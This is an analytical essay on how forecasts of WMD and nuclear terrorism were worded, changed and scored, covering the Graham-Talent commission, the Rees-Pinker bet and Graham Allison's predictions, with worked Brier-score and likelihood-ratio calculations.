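Frist's defenders could also have dropped the ten-year deadline and kept calling an attack inevitable. That would have been a new claim, and the original forecast would still have been wrong.

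### How likely is "highly likely"?

Clinton's forecast was vague about the date and the event, and "highly likely" was vague too. Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who went on to run the CIA's Office of National Estimates, learned in 1951 that people can interpret such phrases very differently. The office had written that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A State Department official asked Kent what odds he had in mind, and was startled when Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, because he had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the sentence with him, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%.

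In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent told this story and proposed a fixed numerical range for each of the main expressions. Colleagues he called "poets" resisted because they thought numbers made judgements based on thin evidence seem too precise. Governments eventually adopted similar systems with different numbers. The table compares Kent's ranges with those in a 2015 directive for American intelligence agencies and in the "yardstick" that British intelligence analysts use.

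| Expression | Kent, 1964 | American directive, 2015 | British yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87–99% | 95–99% | 95% or more |
| Highly likely, or very likely | 87–99%, the same as "almost certain" | 80–95% | 80–90% |
| Likely, or probable | 63–87% | 55–80% | 55–75% |

Both governments would call an event with a 60% chance "likely," but it falls just below Kent's range. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has its own scale and uses the word only for chances of 66% or more.

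Most people who hear a warning on the news have no scale for converting its words into probabilities. Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz gathered the results of 20 studies in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (1990) and found that the average reader took "likely" to mean roughly 70%. Individuals can disagree widely, however. When Andrew and Michael Mauboussin asked about 1,700 people what various phrases meant to them, for a 2018 article in *Harvard Business Review*, the answers for "real possibility" ran from about 20% to about 80%. Kent's colleagues had disagreed by as much about a very similar phrase in 1951.

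On the three scales in the table, Clinton's "highly likely" could mean anything from 80% to 99%. If "a few years" means three to five, his annual probability was between 28% and 78%. That range is wide enough to affect a decision about how fast to build a vaccine stockpile, and it doesn't include the uncertainty about what he meant by a threat or a group.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent two decades collecting and scoring experts' political forecasts, argues that this vagueness suits forecasters. Someone who says that an attack "could well" happen can point to the warning if it does, and can say that they only called it possible if it doesn't. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner give an example of people acting on such language. In 1961 the American military chiefs reviewed the CIA's plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs and gave it a "fair chance" of success.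 The man who wrote those words later said that he had meant odds of three to one against. President Kennedy, who apparently took the phrase as encouragement, approved the invasion, and it failed within days.

Tetlock and Gardner also blame the audience. People tend to treat a 70% forecast as wrong if the event doesn't happen, so forecasters who expect this have a good reason to avoid numbers.

Their remedy is to ask for numbers and judge forecasters on many predictions at once, by checking whether events they gave an 80% chance happened about 80% of the time. This works well for elections and exchange rates but much less well for mass-casualty terrorism, because nobody makes hundreds of forecasts about it that come due within a few years. A number would still have helped in Clinton's case. One quiet period could not have proved him wrong, but people could have compared his estimate with others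 and worked out how much each should change.

### The Rees-Pinker bet

Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, worded his forecast more carefully than either politician. In 2002 he made a prediction on Long Bets, a website for public wagers. Rees (2021) recalls in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* that he bet that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in one event, within "a six-month period starting no later than 31 December 2020". The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker took the other side in 2017 for $400, with the winnings to go to charity.

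Rees wrote some resolution criteria, which Ostertag quotes in *All We Have Is Each Other*. "Bioerror" meant an accident with the same effect as a terrorist attack. The number of casualties would be the highest figure from the World Health Organization, the Centers for Disease Control or a British health authority. It should ideally include people who needed hospital treatment and leave out indirect deaths. According to Hennessy's *Sir Martin Rees and His Thousand-Dollar Bet*, Rees had described the bet differently in his book *Our Final Hour*, as a stake of $1,000 on an incident that would have "killed a million people". Many more people usually need hospital treatment than die, so the version on the website was easier for Rees to win.

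Pinker and Rees disagreed mainly about how much danger comes from the few people who are both willing and able to cause mass destruction. Pinker argued that few people want senseless destruction, and that only a small fraction of those have the knowledge and discipline to engineer a dangerous germ. He also thought any unprecedented extreme event was unlikely. Rees replied that rare, extreme events account for most of the risk, and that one successful attack is too many if the damage spreads worldwide. He worried more about a deranged loner trained in biotechnology than about terrorist groups with definite aims, which he expected to avoid a weapon they couldn't control.

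Covid-19 killed about 1.8 million people in 2020, which was clearly enough to meet the bet's threshold. But the bet excluded natural pandemics, so the winner depended on where the virus had come from. Pinker had won if it had passed to humans from an animal without any help from scientists, while Rees had won if it had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, the Chinese city where the outbreak began, because that would be a bioerror. The definition didn't settle some other cases, such as a scientist catching an unaltered bat virus while collecting samples in a cave.

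When the bet fell due in January 2021, most experts favoured an animal origin, but Rees and Pinker agreed at once to wait for better evidence. On 2 June, *The next global disaster is on its way, and we aren't ready* (2021), a column in The Star, said it was "already clear" that Rees had won. Two weeks later, Rees and Pinker wrote that their bet "may never be settled".

Rees and Pinker eventually settled the bet by changing the question. In 2022, according to the science writer Matt Ridley, they agreed that Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two of 11 listed public health agencies had stated that Covid more likely than not began with a laboratory leak. They took the rule from a question on the forecasting website Metaculus, *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim*. In *Betting men*, a letter to the *Spectator*, Pinker (2024) explained that a bet needs a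 fixed criterion and a deadline, and that theirs had been "too-vague-to-settle" without them.

The new rule was clear, but it meant that Pinker would win if the agencies said nothing. Ridley, a friend of both men who thinks a laboratory leak was the likely cause, went through the list of agencies in December 2024 and found none that had taken Rees's side. Most had expressed no view. He thought it hopeless to expect one from the Chinese agency, and Public Health England no longer existed. The typical forecaster on Metaculus gave the two statements a 2% chance. That figure mostly reflects how rarely health agencies make such statements, and is not an estimate of the chance of a laboratory leak. The year ended without any sign of the statements, so Pinker won under the agreed rule.

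Neither bettor thought this answered the scientific question. Rees told Ridley that the odds had shifted towards a laboratory origin. Pinker said he was uncertain but would put the chance of a laboratory leak at 0.6. He therefore thought he should probably lose the bet, although he expected to win it.

A different judge could have decided the question the other way. In January 2025, less than a month after the deadline, the CIA released an assessment that a laboratory origin was more likely than a natural one. Fortune (2025) reported that the agency had "low confidence" in this conclusion and had based it on no new intelligence. The CIA isn't a public health agency, so its view would not have counted even if it had come in time. The year before, in Good Judgment's *Superforecasting the Origins of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024), more than 50 superforecasters, people with outstanding records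 in forecasting tournaments, had put the probability of a natural origin at 74%. The dispute continued in July 2026, when the White House accused Anthony Fauci, formerly the government's best-known infectious disease expert, of promoting the natural explanation, according to the Times of Oman's *White House reignites COVID lab-leak debate* (2026).

Even proof of a laboratory leak would reveal little about terrorism, because Rees's forecast covered both terror and error, and a leak would confirm only error. Someone could accept that Rees deserved to win the bet and still think, with Pinker, that very few people have both the wish and the skill to start a pandemic on purpose.

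A much larger bet on Covid's origin could be settled without proof. In *Open Thread 446*, published in August 2026, the blogger behind Astral Codex Ten wrote that he had won $250,000 by betting that two more years of evidence would not lead superforecasters to favour a laboratory leak. He admitted that his view of where the virus came from was only part of his reason for betting. At least as important was his belief that decisive evidence rarely turns up four to six years after a disputed event, and that people rarely change their minds without it.

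## The Graham-Talent commission's forecast for 2013

The Graham-Talent commission made the best-known forecast of terrorism with weapons of mass destruction in a single sentence at the top of its executive summary. Rees and Pinker had written rules to argue over, but this forecast had none for deciding what would count as an attack, or as enough action to prevent one.

The 2007 law that created the Graham-Talent Commission gave it 180 days to assess everything the US government was doing to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction and to keep them from terrorists. Congressional leaders announced the appointments on 16 May 2008, according to the commission's *Newsroom* page, and the members first met later that month.

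The commission had nine members, including Bob Graham, a Democrat from Florida, and Jim Talent, a Republican from Missouri. The Belfer Center's *WMD Panel Releases Report to Congress* names the others as Graham Allison, a Harvard specialist in nuclear terrorism; Robin Cleveland, who had worked at the World Bank; the diplomat Wendy Sherman; Stephen Rademaker, a United Nations adviser on disarmament; the former congressman Timothy Roemer; Rich Verma, a former Senate aide on national security; and Henry Sokolski, who ran a research group on nuclear proliferation. None was a biologist by profession, although the commission came to regard biological weapons as the more likely danger.

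The members of the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism, with a staff of more than two dozen, interviewed over 250 officials and outside experts, held eight major meetings and one public hearing, and travelled to London, Vienna, Moscow and a nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. On 20 September 2008 they were in Kuwait, waiting for a flight to Islamabad, when a bomb wrecked the Marriott Hotel where they had planned to stay, killing more than fifty people. The commission opened its report with this near miss. The attack must have made terrorism vivid to the members, but the bomb was conventional and provided no evidence about the weapons they were studying.

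### The forecast and its condition

All nine commissioners signed *World at Risk*, which came out in early December 2008. The forecast in its executive summary has four parts.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Condition | "unless the world community acts decisively and with great urgency" |
| Probability | "more likely than not" |
| Event | a weapon of mass destruction "used in a terrorist attack somewhere in the world" |
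| Deadline | the end of 2013 |

The commissioners added that terrorists were more likely to be able to get and use a biological weapon than a nuclear one, which compares only two of the four types of weapon. The commission had set chemical weapons aside as less deadly. At a hearing in January 2009, Graham gave Representative Vic Snyder two more reasons: the commission had had only six months, and emergency services already had practice with chemical leaks. These are fair reasons for leaving chemical weapons out of a study, but terrorists had used chemical weapons more than any other type, so the commission was estimating the likelihood of an event that it had largely chosen not to examine.

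The forecast began to appear without its condition almost at once. Graham's press statement on the report's release kept the "unless" clause but changed "more likely than not" to "likely", which most people take to mean something stronger. *WMD Attack Likely By 2013*, Kelemen's radio report for NPR, included a recording of Graham giving the event, the odds and the deadline without the condition.

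The headlines that the commission collected on its website left out the forecast's condition. CNN's "Biological terror attack likely by 2013, panel says" also mentioned only one of the four types of weapon. The Hill, a Washington newspaper, forecast a "major terrorist attack", although the commission's sentence gave no size. The trade newsletter Space & Missile Defense Report (2008) also omitted the condition, but Kramer (2009), in *Preventing an attack*, kept it. ABC News opened its story without the condition and then quoted the whole sentence, as the Institute for Public Accuracy's *WMD Report* shows. In January 2010, Physics Today's *Can the US prevent a WMD attack?* (2010) summarized an NPR story and gave the finding as the chances of a chemical or biological attack in the next three years being "better than ever".

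Graham also changed the condition. He told the House Armed Services Committee on 22 January 2009 that an attack was more likely than not "on the current trajectory", according to the committee's transcript, *Preventing Weapons of Mass Destruction Proliferation and Terrorism* (2010). A trajectory could include the work that governments were already doing and planned to continue. If they merely kept it up, Graham's version would still apply, while a defender of the original could ask whether that work had been decisive enough.

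Graham and Talent spoke at George Washington University in October 2009, and neither seems to have mentioned a condition. *Former Senators Warn of Biological Weapon Attack* (Muir, 2010) quotes Talent as saying that an attack was "not only possible but probable within a five-year period". He probably meant the original five years, ending in 2013, but a listener couldn't have known that and might have counted from that evening to October 2014.

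### What lay beneath the estimate

In an interview on 7 January 2009, Sokolski said that the prediction he had signed depended on a government estimate, according to Arms Control Today's *WMD Commission Issues Findings*. He said the attack in this estimate could be a "single letter bomb that might kill one or several people". By "letter bomb" he presumably meant a letter containing something like anthrax, since a letter containing explosives isn't a weapon of mass destruction in the everyday sense. The estimate also allowed for a nuclear attack, rated "extremely unlikely", and for no attack at all.

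This is one member's account, and he was unhappy with the report for other reasons. In *Additional View of Commissioner Henry Sokolski*, published alongside the report, he agreed that biological terrorism was more likely than nuclear terrorism but argued that the commission had neglected the spread of nuclear weapons to new states. He complained of rushed deadlines and poor access to intelligence. Fewer than half of the commissioners, for example, received the single classified briefing on North Korea. He didn't mention the 2013 estimate in that statement. Still, Graham partly supported his account two weeks after the interview, when he told the House committee that the odds were the intelligence community's assessment as well as the commission's.

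If Sokolski was right, a good part of the probability may have come from small attacks. The appropriate response to the forecast depends heavily on the size of the attack, because a better-than-even chance that someone in the world will post a lethal letter within five years is a reason to monitor the mail, while the same chance of an attack that empties a city would justify reorganising the government.

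*World at Risk* itself contains evidence that a mass-casualty attack was unlikely. The commissioners accepted intelligence estimates that terrorists' biological capabilities were "rudimentary", and reported the view of officials and outside experts that no terrorist group could yet carry out a mass-casualty biological attack. They wrote that Aum Shinrikyo's failure, despite its money and scientists, was a warning against exaggerating the threat. They also reported that al-Qaeda probably had neither the material nor the expertise for a nuclear bomb. In 2009, Leitenberg contrasted the word "rudimentary" with the testimony of a senior homeland security official, who had told Congress that a biological capability was within terrorists' reach.

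The commissioners' reply was that terrorists could improve quickly if they recruited skilled scientists, so the government should worry more about biologists turning to terrorism than about terrorists learning biology. The anthrax letters, which the FBI attributed to an Army scientist, made this a serious argument. It explains how the danger could grow, but putting the probability above one half also requires some idea of how often such scientists turn to terrorism. The commissioners conceded that the bioterrorism threat was difficult to quantify.

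Graham and Talent explained their reasoning more fully in the WMD Commission's January 2010 report card, *Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism*. They gave four factors: terrorists were trying to get weapons of mass destruction; the weapons suited their tactics, since a small group could do enormous damage with them; terrorist networks had the reach and organisation to obtain and use them; and the spread of nuclear material and biotechnology was making this easier. These factors bear on whether an attack is possible and whether the risk is rising, but they don't show whether the chance of an attack by 2013 was 51% or 10%.

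The third factor also shows how the claim had become stronger. In 2008 the commissioners had called terrorists' biological capabilities rudimentary. Fourteen months later Graham and Talent wrote that making and using biological weapons was "well within their present capabilities". Two lines further down, they wrote that al-Qaeda would acquire this capability if it recruited skilled bioscientists, which implies that al-Qaeda didn't yet have it.

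People kept asking Talent why the commission had chosen 2013. He told the House committee that the members had concluded from their interviews, reading and travel that the threat was near-term, not 10 or 25 years away. He said they wanted to stress this because Washington tends to put off important things in favour of urgent ones. In January 2010 he added that no intelligence pointed to an attack in 2013 itself. The date seems to have been partly a judgement about timing and partly a way to get busy people to act.

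When the report came out, David Albright, a physicist who ran a research institute on nuclear proliferation, told Kelemen that such odds would be hard to defend technically, and that the commissioners knew a number would get everyone's attention and lead to more action. Albright didn't accuse them of making the odds up. A group can sincerely believe that an attack is more likely than not and also publish that belief because it will make headlines. But the forecast was then meant to attract attention as well as to estimate the risk, and a vaguely defined event was well suited to attracting attention.

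### Harman's objection and the cost of the letters

Jane Harman, the California Democrat who chaired the House subcommittee on intelligence and terrorism risk, said on 2 December 2008 that "It's time to retire the fear card." She wanted Congress to inform Americans instead of terrifying them with "alarming details about possible threats". The commissioners had written that they meant neither to frighten nor to reassure.

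Nine days later Graham made a point that answers part of her criticism, although Arms Control Today doesn't present it as a reply to her. He said that the anthrax letters of 2001 had killed five people but cost the government and the economy billions of dollars. *World at Risk* cites Leonard Cole, a professor at Rutgers University, who estimated the cost at more than $6 billion. The letters contained about 15 grams of dried spores in all.

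So a small attack can do great harm, and even the letter in Sokolski's account would be worth preventing. But Graham usually described a much larger attack. On the day the 2010 report card came out, he complained that people thought of a biological attack as seven letters, which in scale had been much less than mass destruction. He told Warner, in *'F' for Obama Administration's Biological Attack Readiness*, that he had in mind a truck spraying anthrax through a major American city and potentially affecting hundreds of thousands of people. The report card forecast an attack that would "fundamentally change the character of life for the world's democracies".

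Lynne Kidder helped run the organisation that Graham and Talent set up after the commission closed. In an interview published as *Randall Larsen and Lynne Kidder on USA bio-response* (Muehlhauser, 2014), she said there had been "great confusion" because some people used "a biological attack" to mean the 2001 letters and others to mean a catastrophe threatening hundreds of thousands of lives. She and her colleagues therefore drew up a scale of six scenarios for a 2011 study, from a small release of a non-contagious agent to a global crisis. Readers in 2008 would have learned far more from a separate probability for each of these scenarios than from one probability for "a weapon of mass destruction".

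### Did the world act?

Acting "decisively" has no agreed measure, but Graham and Talent came close to supplying one. Congress extended the commission for a second year, and in January 2010 they gave the US government 17 grades for how well it had followed their recommendations. The tally below ignores pluses and minuses.

| Grade | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | Reviewing the security of dangerous pathogens; a strategy for tracing the source of germs |
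| B | 4 | Promoting the Biological Weapons Convention |
| C | 4 | Disease surveillance |
| D | 1 | Oversight of high-containment laboratories |
| F | 3 | Rapid response to a biological attack; congressional oversight; recruiting security experts |
| Incomplete | 1 | Policy towards Pakistan |

The sixteen letter grades average 2.3, or a C-plus, on the American school scale, where an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0. The F for rapid response attracted the most attention. Graham and Talent pointed to the 2009 influenza pandemic, when the government had months of warning and the epidemic still peaked before most Americans could get the vaccine. They estimated that developing the medicines and vaccines the country needed would cost $3.4 billion a year, and Congress had provided less than a tenth of that.

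The grades are an imperfect test of the condition. They cover only one government, while the forecast referred to the whole world, and they measure compliance more than safety. Randall Larsen, the commission's executive director in its second year, told Muehlhauser that the government earned its A for tracing germs by writing a strategy, and that the grade did not measure whether investigators could trace an attack. A better response would also mainly reduce the deaths after an attack, though Graham argued that it would deter terrorists from trying as well.

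Graham and Talent wrote that in the 14 months since the forecast, "the risk has continued to grow." Graham told Warner that the odds had "probably gone up" over that period. Graham and Talent praised President Obama's work on nuclear security but said that he had not shown the same urgency about biological weapons, which the two men considered the more likely danger.

In October 2011 the WMD Center, a non-profit organisation that Graham and Talent had helped to found, published a second report card, the *Bio-Response Report Card* (2011). Its assessment of readiness for large attacks was no more favourable than the first. The country had become better at handling small attacks but was still unprepared for large ones, as CIDRAP News' *Biodefense report card says US still unprepared* (2011) reported. With a little over two years left, the forecasters evidently did not think that the world had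 acted decisively, so by their own account the forecast applied. It would be hard for them to argue later that decisive action had cancelled it.

In the 2010 report card, Graham and Talent said that luck might also prevent the attack. Hostile groups might become less dangerous, or an attack might fail, like the attempt to bring down an airliner over Detroit on Christmas Day 2009. They were right, but a probability already allows for luck. If the chance of an attack is 51%, the other 49% includes the cases in which a bomb doesn't go off or the plotters lose interest.

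They then advised planning as if whatever was likely to happen "WILL occur" unless the trend changed. That may be a prudent rule for emergency planners, but it discards the probability, so a 51% chance and a 99% chance lead to the same plans. It also turns "more likely than not" back into "not if but when", with a deadline added.

### Did the attack happen?

Whether the forecast came true depends on how large an attack has to be to count. The table compares three readings of the forecast with the incidents of 2009 to 2013.

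| Reading | What counts | What happened by the end of 2013 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Terrorists kill at least 100 people with the agent or device itself | No known case | False |
| Middle | Terrorists kill at least one person with it | No confirmed case; disputed sarin attacks in Syria | Probably false |
| Loose | Anyone outside a government uses a listed agent against people | Ricin letters, April and May 2013 | True |

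The commissioners mostly talked as though they meant the strict reading. Their choice of which weapons to study suggests this, and Graham told the House committee in January 2009 that, "thanks to God", terrorists had not yet used a weapon of mass destruction anywhere in the world. He knew about the Tokyo subway attack and the anthrax letters, and the report he was presenting describes the letters at length, so his statement makes sense only if neither counted. By that standard, the commission was giving better than even odds within five years to an event that had never happened.

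The middle reading fits Sokolski's description of the underlying estimate. The doubtful cases are all in Syria. In March 2013 a chemical attack killed about two dozen people at Khan al-Assal, near Aleppo. The Syrian government and its Russian allies blamed rebels for this attack and for the far larger one at Ghouta that August. United Nations human rights investigators later reported that the agents used in the two places had the same hallmarks, and that the attackers at Ghouta probably had access to the army's stockpile, which makes it less likely that rebels were responsible. Anyone who accepts the Syrian government's version of Ghouta must score the forecast as true even on the strict reading.

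The ricin letters satisfy the loose reading, and the commission's definition of biological weapons includes ricin. On this reading the commission was also right that the weapon would be biological. But the letters killed nobody, and the two senders were hardly terrorists in the usual sense. James Everett Dutschke wanted to frame a local rival, and Shannon Richardson her husband. If letters like these are enough, the probability the commission gave was far too low. It should have been 90% or more, because chlorine bombs had gone off repeatedly in Iraq in 2006 and 2007 and small poisonings of this kind happen every few years.

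On the strict reading, the attack did not happen. That reading is the fairest because it matches what Graham and Talent told Congress and the public they feared.

### How much "more likely than not" risks

The usual way to score a forecast like this is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the square of the difference between the outcome and the forecast probability, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

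The lowest whole-number percentage that fits "more likely than not" is 51%. With no attack, a 51% forecast scores (0.51 − 0)², or about 0.26. The table compares this score with those of someone who says 50% because they have no idea and a sceptic who says 5%.

| Probability given | Score if no attack | Score if an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.90 |

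A forecast of 51% scores only 0.01 worse than a forecast of 50% if no attack happens, and only 0.01 better if one does. The sceptic takes a real risk, because a forecast near zero scores almost perfectly if there is no attack and terribly if there is one. By this measure, the sceptic's forecast was bolder than the commission's, although newspapers covered the commission's as the bold one.

In January 2010 Graham described the original odds as slightly more than 50/50 and said that they had since risen, though "more likely than not" could by itself mean 80%, which would score 0.64 with no attack. His press statement said "likely", which readers may have taken as a stronger forecast than the commissioners could be held to, nearer the 70% that Mosteller and Youtz found. A 70% forecast with no attack scores 0.49.

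The deadline passing without an attack is also only modest evidence about who was right. Someone who gave the attack a 51% chance gave a 49% chance to five years without one, while the sceptic gave that outcome 95%. It was therefore about twice as likely on the sceptic's view. A reader who thought the two views equally likely when the report came out should have ended 2013 about two-thirds confident in the sceptic's.

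The years since then are more informative. To see what the forecast implies about them, suppose that the chance over five years was an even 50% and that the annual probability *p* was the same each year. Then

(1 − *p*)⁵ = 0.5

The fifth root of 0.5 is about 0.87, so *p* is about 13% a year. If that rate had held from the start of 2009 to the end of 2026, the chance of 18 years with no qualifying attack would be 0.87¹⁸, or about 8%. On the strict reading, there has been no qualifying attack so far. The sceptic's 5% over five years is about 1% a year, which makes the chance of no attack in the same 18 years about 83%. The likelihood ratio in the sceptic's favour has grown from two to one to about ten to one.

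The commissioners never said the annual risk would stay constant, and they made no forecast for the years after 2013, but they did say that the margin of safety was shrinking. If the annual risk had started at 13% and risen, 18 quiet years would be even more surprising. Defending the original estimate requires supposing that the danger was high in 2008 and then fell a good deal. That may be true, but Graham and Talent reported the opposite in 2010.

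The forecast does better under the middle reading, which counts attacks that kill at least one person. In August 2015 Islamic State fired sulfur mustard into the Syrian town of Marea, and international inspectors concluded that it had very probably killed a baby. If that was the first qualifying attack, it came less than two years after the deadline. At 13% a year, the chance of no such attack in the six years from 2009 to 2014 is about 43%, so the estimate looks reasonable on this reading, although the weapon used at Marea was chemical and the attackers governed territory. The commission didn't say, however, that it meant this kind of attack.

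### After the deadline

The commission closed early in 2010, and its members encouraged Graham and Talent to continue the biological part of its work. They did so through the WMD Center, with Larsen as chief executive and Kidder as president. The center spent $500,000 of foundation money on its 2011 report card. In a passage quoted by Defense Daily, it warned that modern biotechnology gave small groups the means for a "game-changing bio-attack" that only states could once have carried out, and that small teams would be able to make increasingly powerful weapons "in the future". The quoted passage gives neither a date nor a probability. Larsen was chief executive until 2012, a year before the forecast fell due.

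Graham lived until 2024, but no statement by him or Talent about the missed deadline is easy to find. They may well have discussed it somewhere less prominent. The closest thing to a comment from their circle is the interview that Larsen and Kidder gave to the researcher Luke Muehlhauser, published on 9 March 2014, ten weeks after the deadline. Muehlhauser asked mainly about the 2011 report card. When he raised published criticism of the commission's grades, Larsen defended them in detail. Nobody mentioned the forecast. Larsen said that the country's leaders still didn't appreciate the threat. He also said that people could now make weapons as deadly as nuclear ones from equipment bought on the internet and germs found in nature, but he didn't say when he expected anyone to use one.

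## Graham Allison's nuclear forecasts for 2014 and 2024

In 2004, Graham Allison wrote that a nuclear terrorist attack was "more likely than not in the decade ahead". He meant a nuclear explosion, not a radiological weapon. The forecast hardly needed resolution criteria, because nobody would dispute whether a nuclear bomb had gone off in a city. In 2008 he signed the Graham-Talent commission's forecast, which used nearly the same words.

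Allison's forecast and the commission's are compatible. A 51% chance over ten years, spread evenly, is a 30% chance over the five years the commission covered. The commission thought a biological attack more likely than a nuclear one, so the chance of a biological attack would have to be above 30%. If the two risks were independent, the chance of at least one attack would be just over half. Allison's figure is much harder to reconcile with the government estimate Sokolski described, in which a nuclear attack was "extremely unlikely".

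### America or anywhere

Allison had been an assistant secretary of defence under President Clinton and had worked on getting Soviet warheads out of Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. In *How to Stop Nuclear Terror*, a 2004 article for *Foreign Affairs*, he named the United States as the target. In his book *Nuclear Terrorism*, published later that year, he wrote of an attack "on America". That November he told an audience at the Carnegie Council in New York that he meant a bomb in "an American city".

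Allison's target and deadline then changed. Nukes of Hazard (2007), a blog on nuclear policy, quoted a newspaper article in which he still named the United States and said "in the decade ahead", which now meant by 2017. The following April, in The Washington Times' *Nuclear Attack a Worst-Case Reality?*, he returned to 2014 but widened the target to "one of the great cities of the world". By 2018 he remembered the book's forecast as covering an explosion "somewhere in the world".

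| Date | Target | Deadline | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2004, article | The United States | "The decade ahead" | Unless Washington changes course |
| 2004, book | America | "The decade ahead" | If governments keep doing what they are doing |
| November 2004, talk | An American city | Within a decade | If everything stays "on autopilot" |
| 2007, article | The United States | "The decade ahead", now to 2017 | On current trends |
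| April 2008, article | A great city anywhere | 2014 | If governments do "no more and no less" |
| 2018, looking back | Anywhere | End of 2014 | Without significant new prevention |

In 2004, Allison gave a better-than-even chance of a nuclear terrorist attack on America. In 2018, he described the forecast as covering an attack anywhere in the world, so a bomb in Karachi in 2012 would have fulfilled the later description but not the original. The original was the bolder claim, because an attack somewhere in the world is more likely than one in America alone. Terrorists exploded no nuclear bomb anywhere, so every version failed.

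The moving deadline is the more serious fault. If "the decade ahead" restarts each time the author repeats it, the deadline never arrives. In 2008, Allison set a fixed deadline by naming a year.

### Fifty-one dollars against forty-nine

Allison hadn't originally planned to give a time frame. In his 2018 article, he recalled that several referees who read the book before publication told him people in Washington would ask how likely an attack was now. One person quipped that most Washingtonians are moved by things that could happen on their watch. So Allison added to the final text his best judgement that an attack within ten years was "more likely than not".

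Allison also bet colleagues who were more sceptical $51 of his money against $49 of theirs that an act of nuclear terrorism would occur before 31 December 2014. The bet is fair if the probability is exactly 51%, because a 51% chance of winning $49 balances a 49% chance of losing $51. A colleague who put the probability at 1% could expect to make about $50. The terms suggest that Allison believed the probability was close to 51%, though $51 is a small sum for a Harvard professor. He lost the bet and wrote that he was happy to lose.

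Allison openly discussed his missed deadline in the 2018 article and made a second forecast. He wrote that his "gut" told him the odds of a successful attack somewhere in the world before the end of 2024 were 51% or higher. He called this the second flip of the coin, for the decade that began in 2015.

But Allison was writing as of the end of 2017, when three years of that decade had already passed without an attack. His original forecast of 51% over ten years implies an annual probability of about 6.9%. At that rate, the chance of an attack in the remaining seven years was 39%. A 51% chance over seven years requires an annual probability of about 9.7%, so his second forecast implied a higher annual risk than his first. Near the end of the same article, he also gave slightly better than even odds for "the next decade", which a reader in 2018 might have taken to run until 2028.

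No nuclear attack had occurred by the end of 2024. At a probability of 51%, each of the two forecasts has a Brier score of 0.26, the same as the commission's.

### How "inevitable" can be "preventable"

The first half of Allison's book argues that a nuclear terrorist attack is inevitable, and the second half argues that it is preventable. Other critics saw a contradiction, but *Preventing the Unthinkable*, a review in The National Interest, concluded that Allison didn't really mean "inevitable" and only wanted to show that an attack could happen.

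Allison did mean "inevitable", but only on the condition that governments carried on as they were. In that case he expected terrorists to succeed sooner or later, though he thought the risk would fall almost to zero if governments followed his programme. These claims describe two different futures, as Buffett's two charts do. "Inevitable" is also consistent with odds of 51% over ten years, because it sets no deadline.

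Allison thought nuclear terrorism could be prevented because a nuclear explosion requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Neither occurs in nature in usable form, and making either takes an industrial plant, billions of dollars and about a decade, which puts it out of reach of any terrorist group. In his article *Not If, but When*, he summarized the argument as "no fissile material, no nuclear explosion, no nuclear terrorism". He told the Carnegie Council that the United States loses no gold from Fort Knox, so governments could lock up uranium just as well. He thought ordinary terrorism had no such chokepoint and considered further attacks of that kind certain.

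This resolves the paradox but makes the forecast harder to check, because someone has to decide whether governments just kept doing what they were already doing. Allison wrote in 2018 that they had taken thousands of preventive actions since 2004, so the condition in its strictest form, "no more and no less", wasn't met, and he could have called the forecast void and kept his money.

Allison argued that new dangers had cancelled out the progress. Governments had been running faster, he wrote, but also "falling further behind". If so, the risk stayed about as high as he had said, and the years without an attack are a fair test of his estimate.

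### One toss of the coin

Allison stood by his estimate, comparing it to a coin weighted to land heads 51 times in 100. You would learn very little about such a coin from one tails, and two in a row would still come up about one time in four. He wrote that, statistically, it would take "a lifetime of successive decades" without an attack to show that his estimate was wrong.

He is right about a single decade. He exaggerates only mildly about a lifetime if he had in mind the usual scientific convention of rejecting a hypothesis that gives the observed result less than a 5% chance. At his odds, the chance of no attack is 5.8% over four decades and 2.8% over five, so by that standard his estimate could not be rejected until the late 2040s.

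But people who set budgets need to know whose estimate to rely on, which requires comparing Allison's with a rival's rather than refuting it. *Framing the Questions*, Scouras's chapter on how analysts estimate nuclear risks, cites a suitable rival estimate from David Albright, the physicist who later doubted the commission's odds. In 2005 Albright put the chance of nuclear terrorism at less than 1% over ten years. The table uses 1% for his estimate and assumes a reader who at first thinks the two men equally likely to be right.

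| Quiet decades | Chance at Allison's 51% | Chance at Albright's 1% | Likelihood ratio for Albright | Reader's confidence in Albright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 99% | 2 | 67% |
| 2 | 24% | 98% | 4 | 80% |
| 3 | 12% | 97% | 8 | 89% |
| 4 | 6% | 96% | 17 | 94% |
| 5 | 3% | 95% | 34 | 97% |

Each decade without an attack doubles the odds in Albright's favour. Starting from even odds, they were 2 to 1 at the end of 2014, when a reader still had good reason to keep an open mind, and 4 to 1 by the end of 2024. Most people would change their plans over odds of 4 to 1, even though they aren't proof, and reaching them took only two decades. This is hard to see with Allison's coin because it has only one possible weighting. If you picked one of two coins from a drawer, one weighted to land heads 51% of the time and the other 1%, a couple of tails would be good evidence of which you had picked.

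The result also depends on the reader's initial view. Someone who in 2004 thought Allison ten times as likely as Albright to be right should still have favoured Allison in 2024, by about 2.5 to 1. After five decades in all without an attack, that person would favour Albright by more than 3 to 1.

Allison's estimate makes a decade with an attack 51 times as probable as Albright's does. If a bomb went off in the sixth decade, after five quiet ones, the reader who had started with even odds would end up favouring Allison by about 3 to 2. A long quiet period can therefore justify confidence that the risk is low, but a single attack could overturn that confidence.

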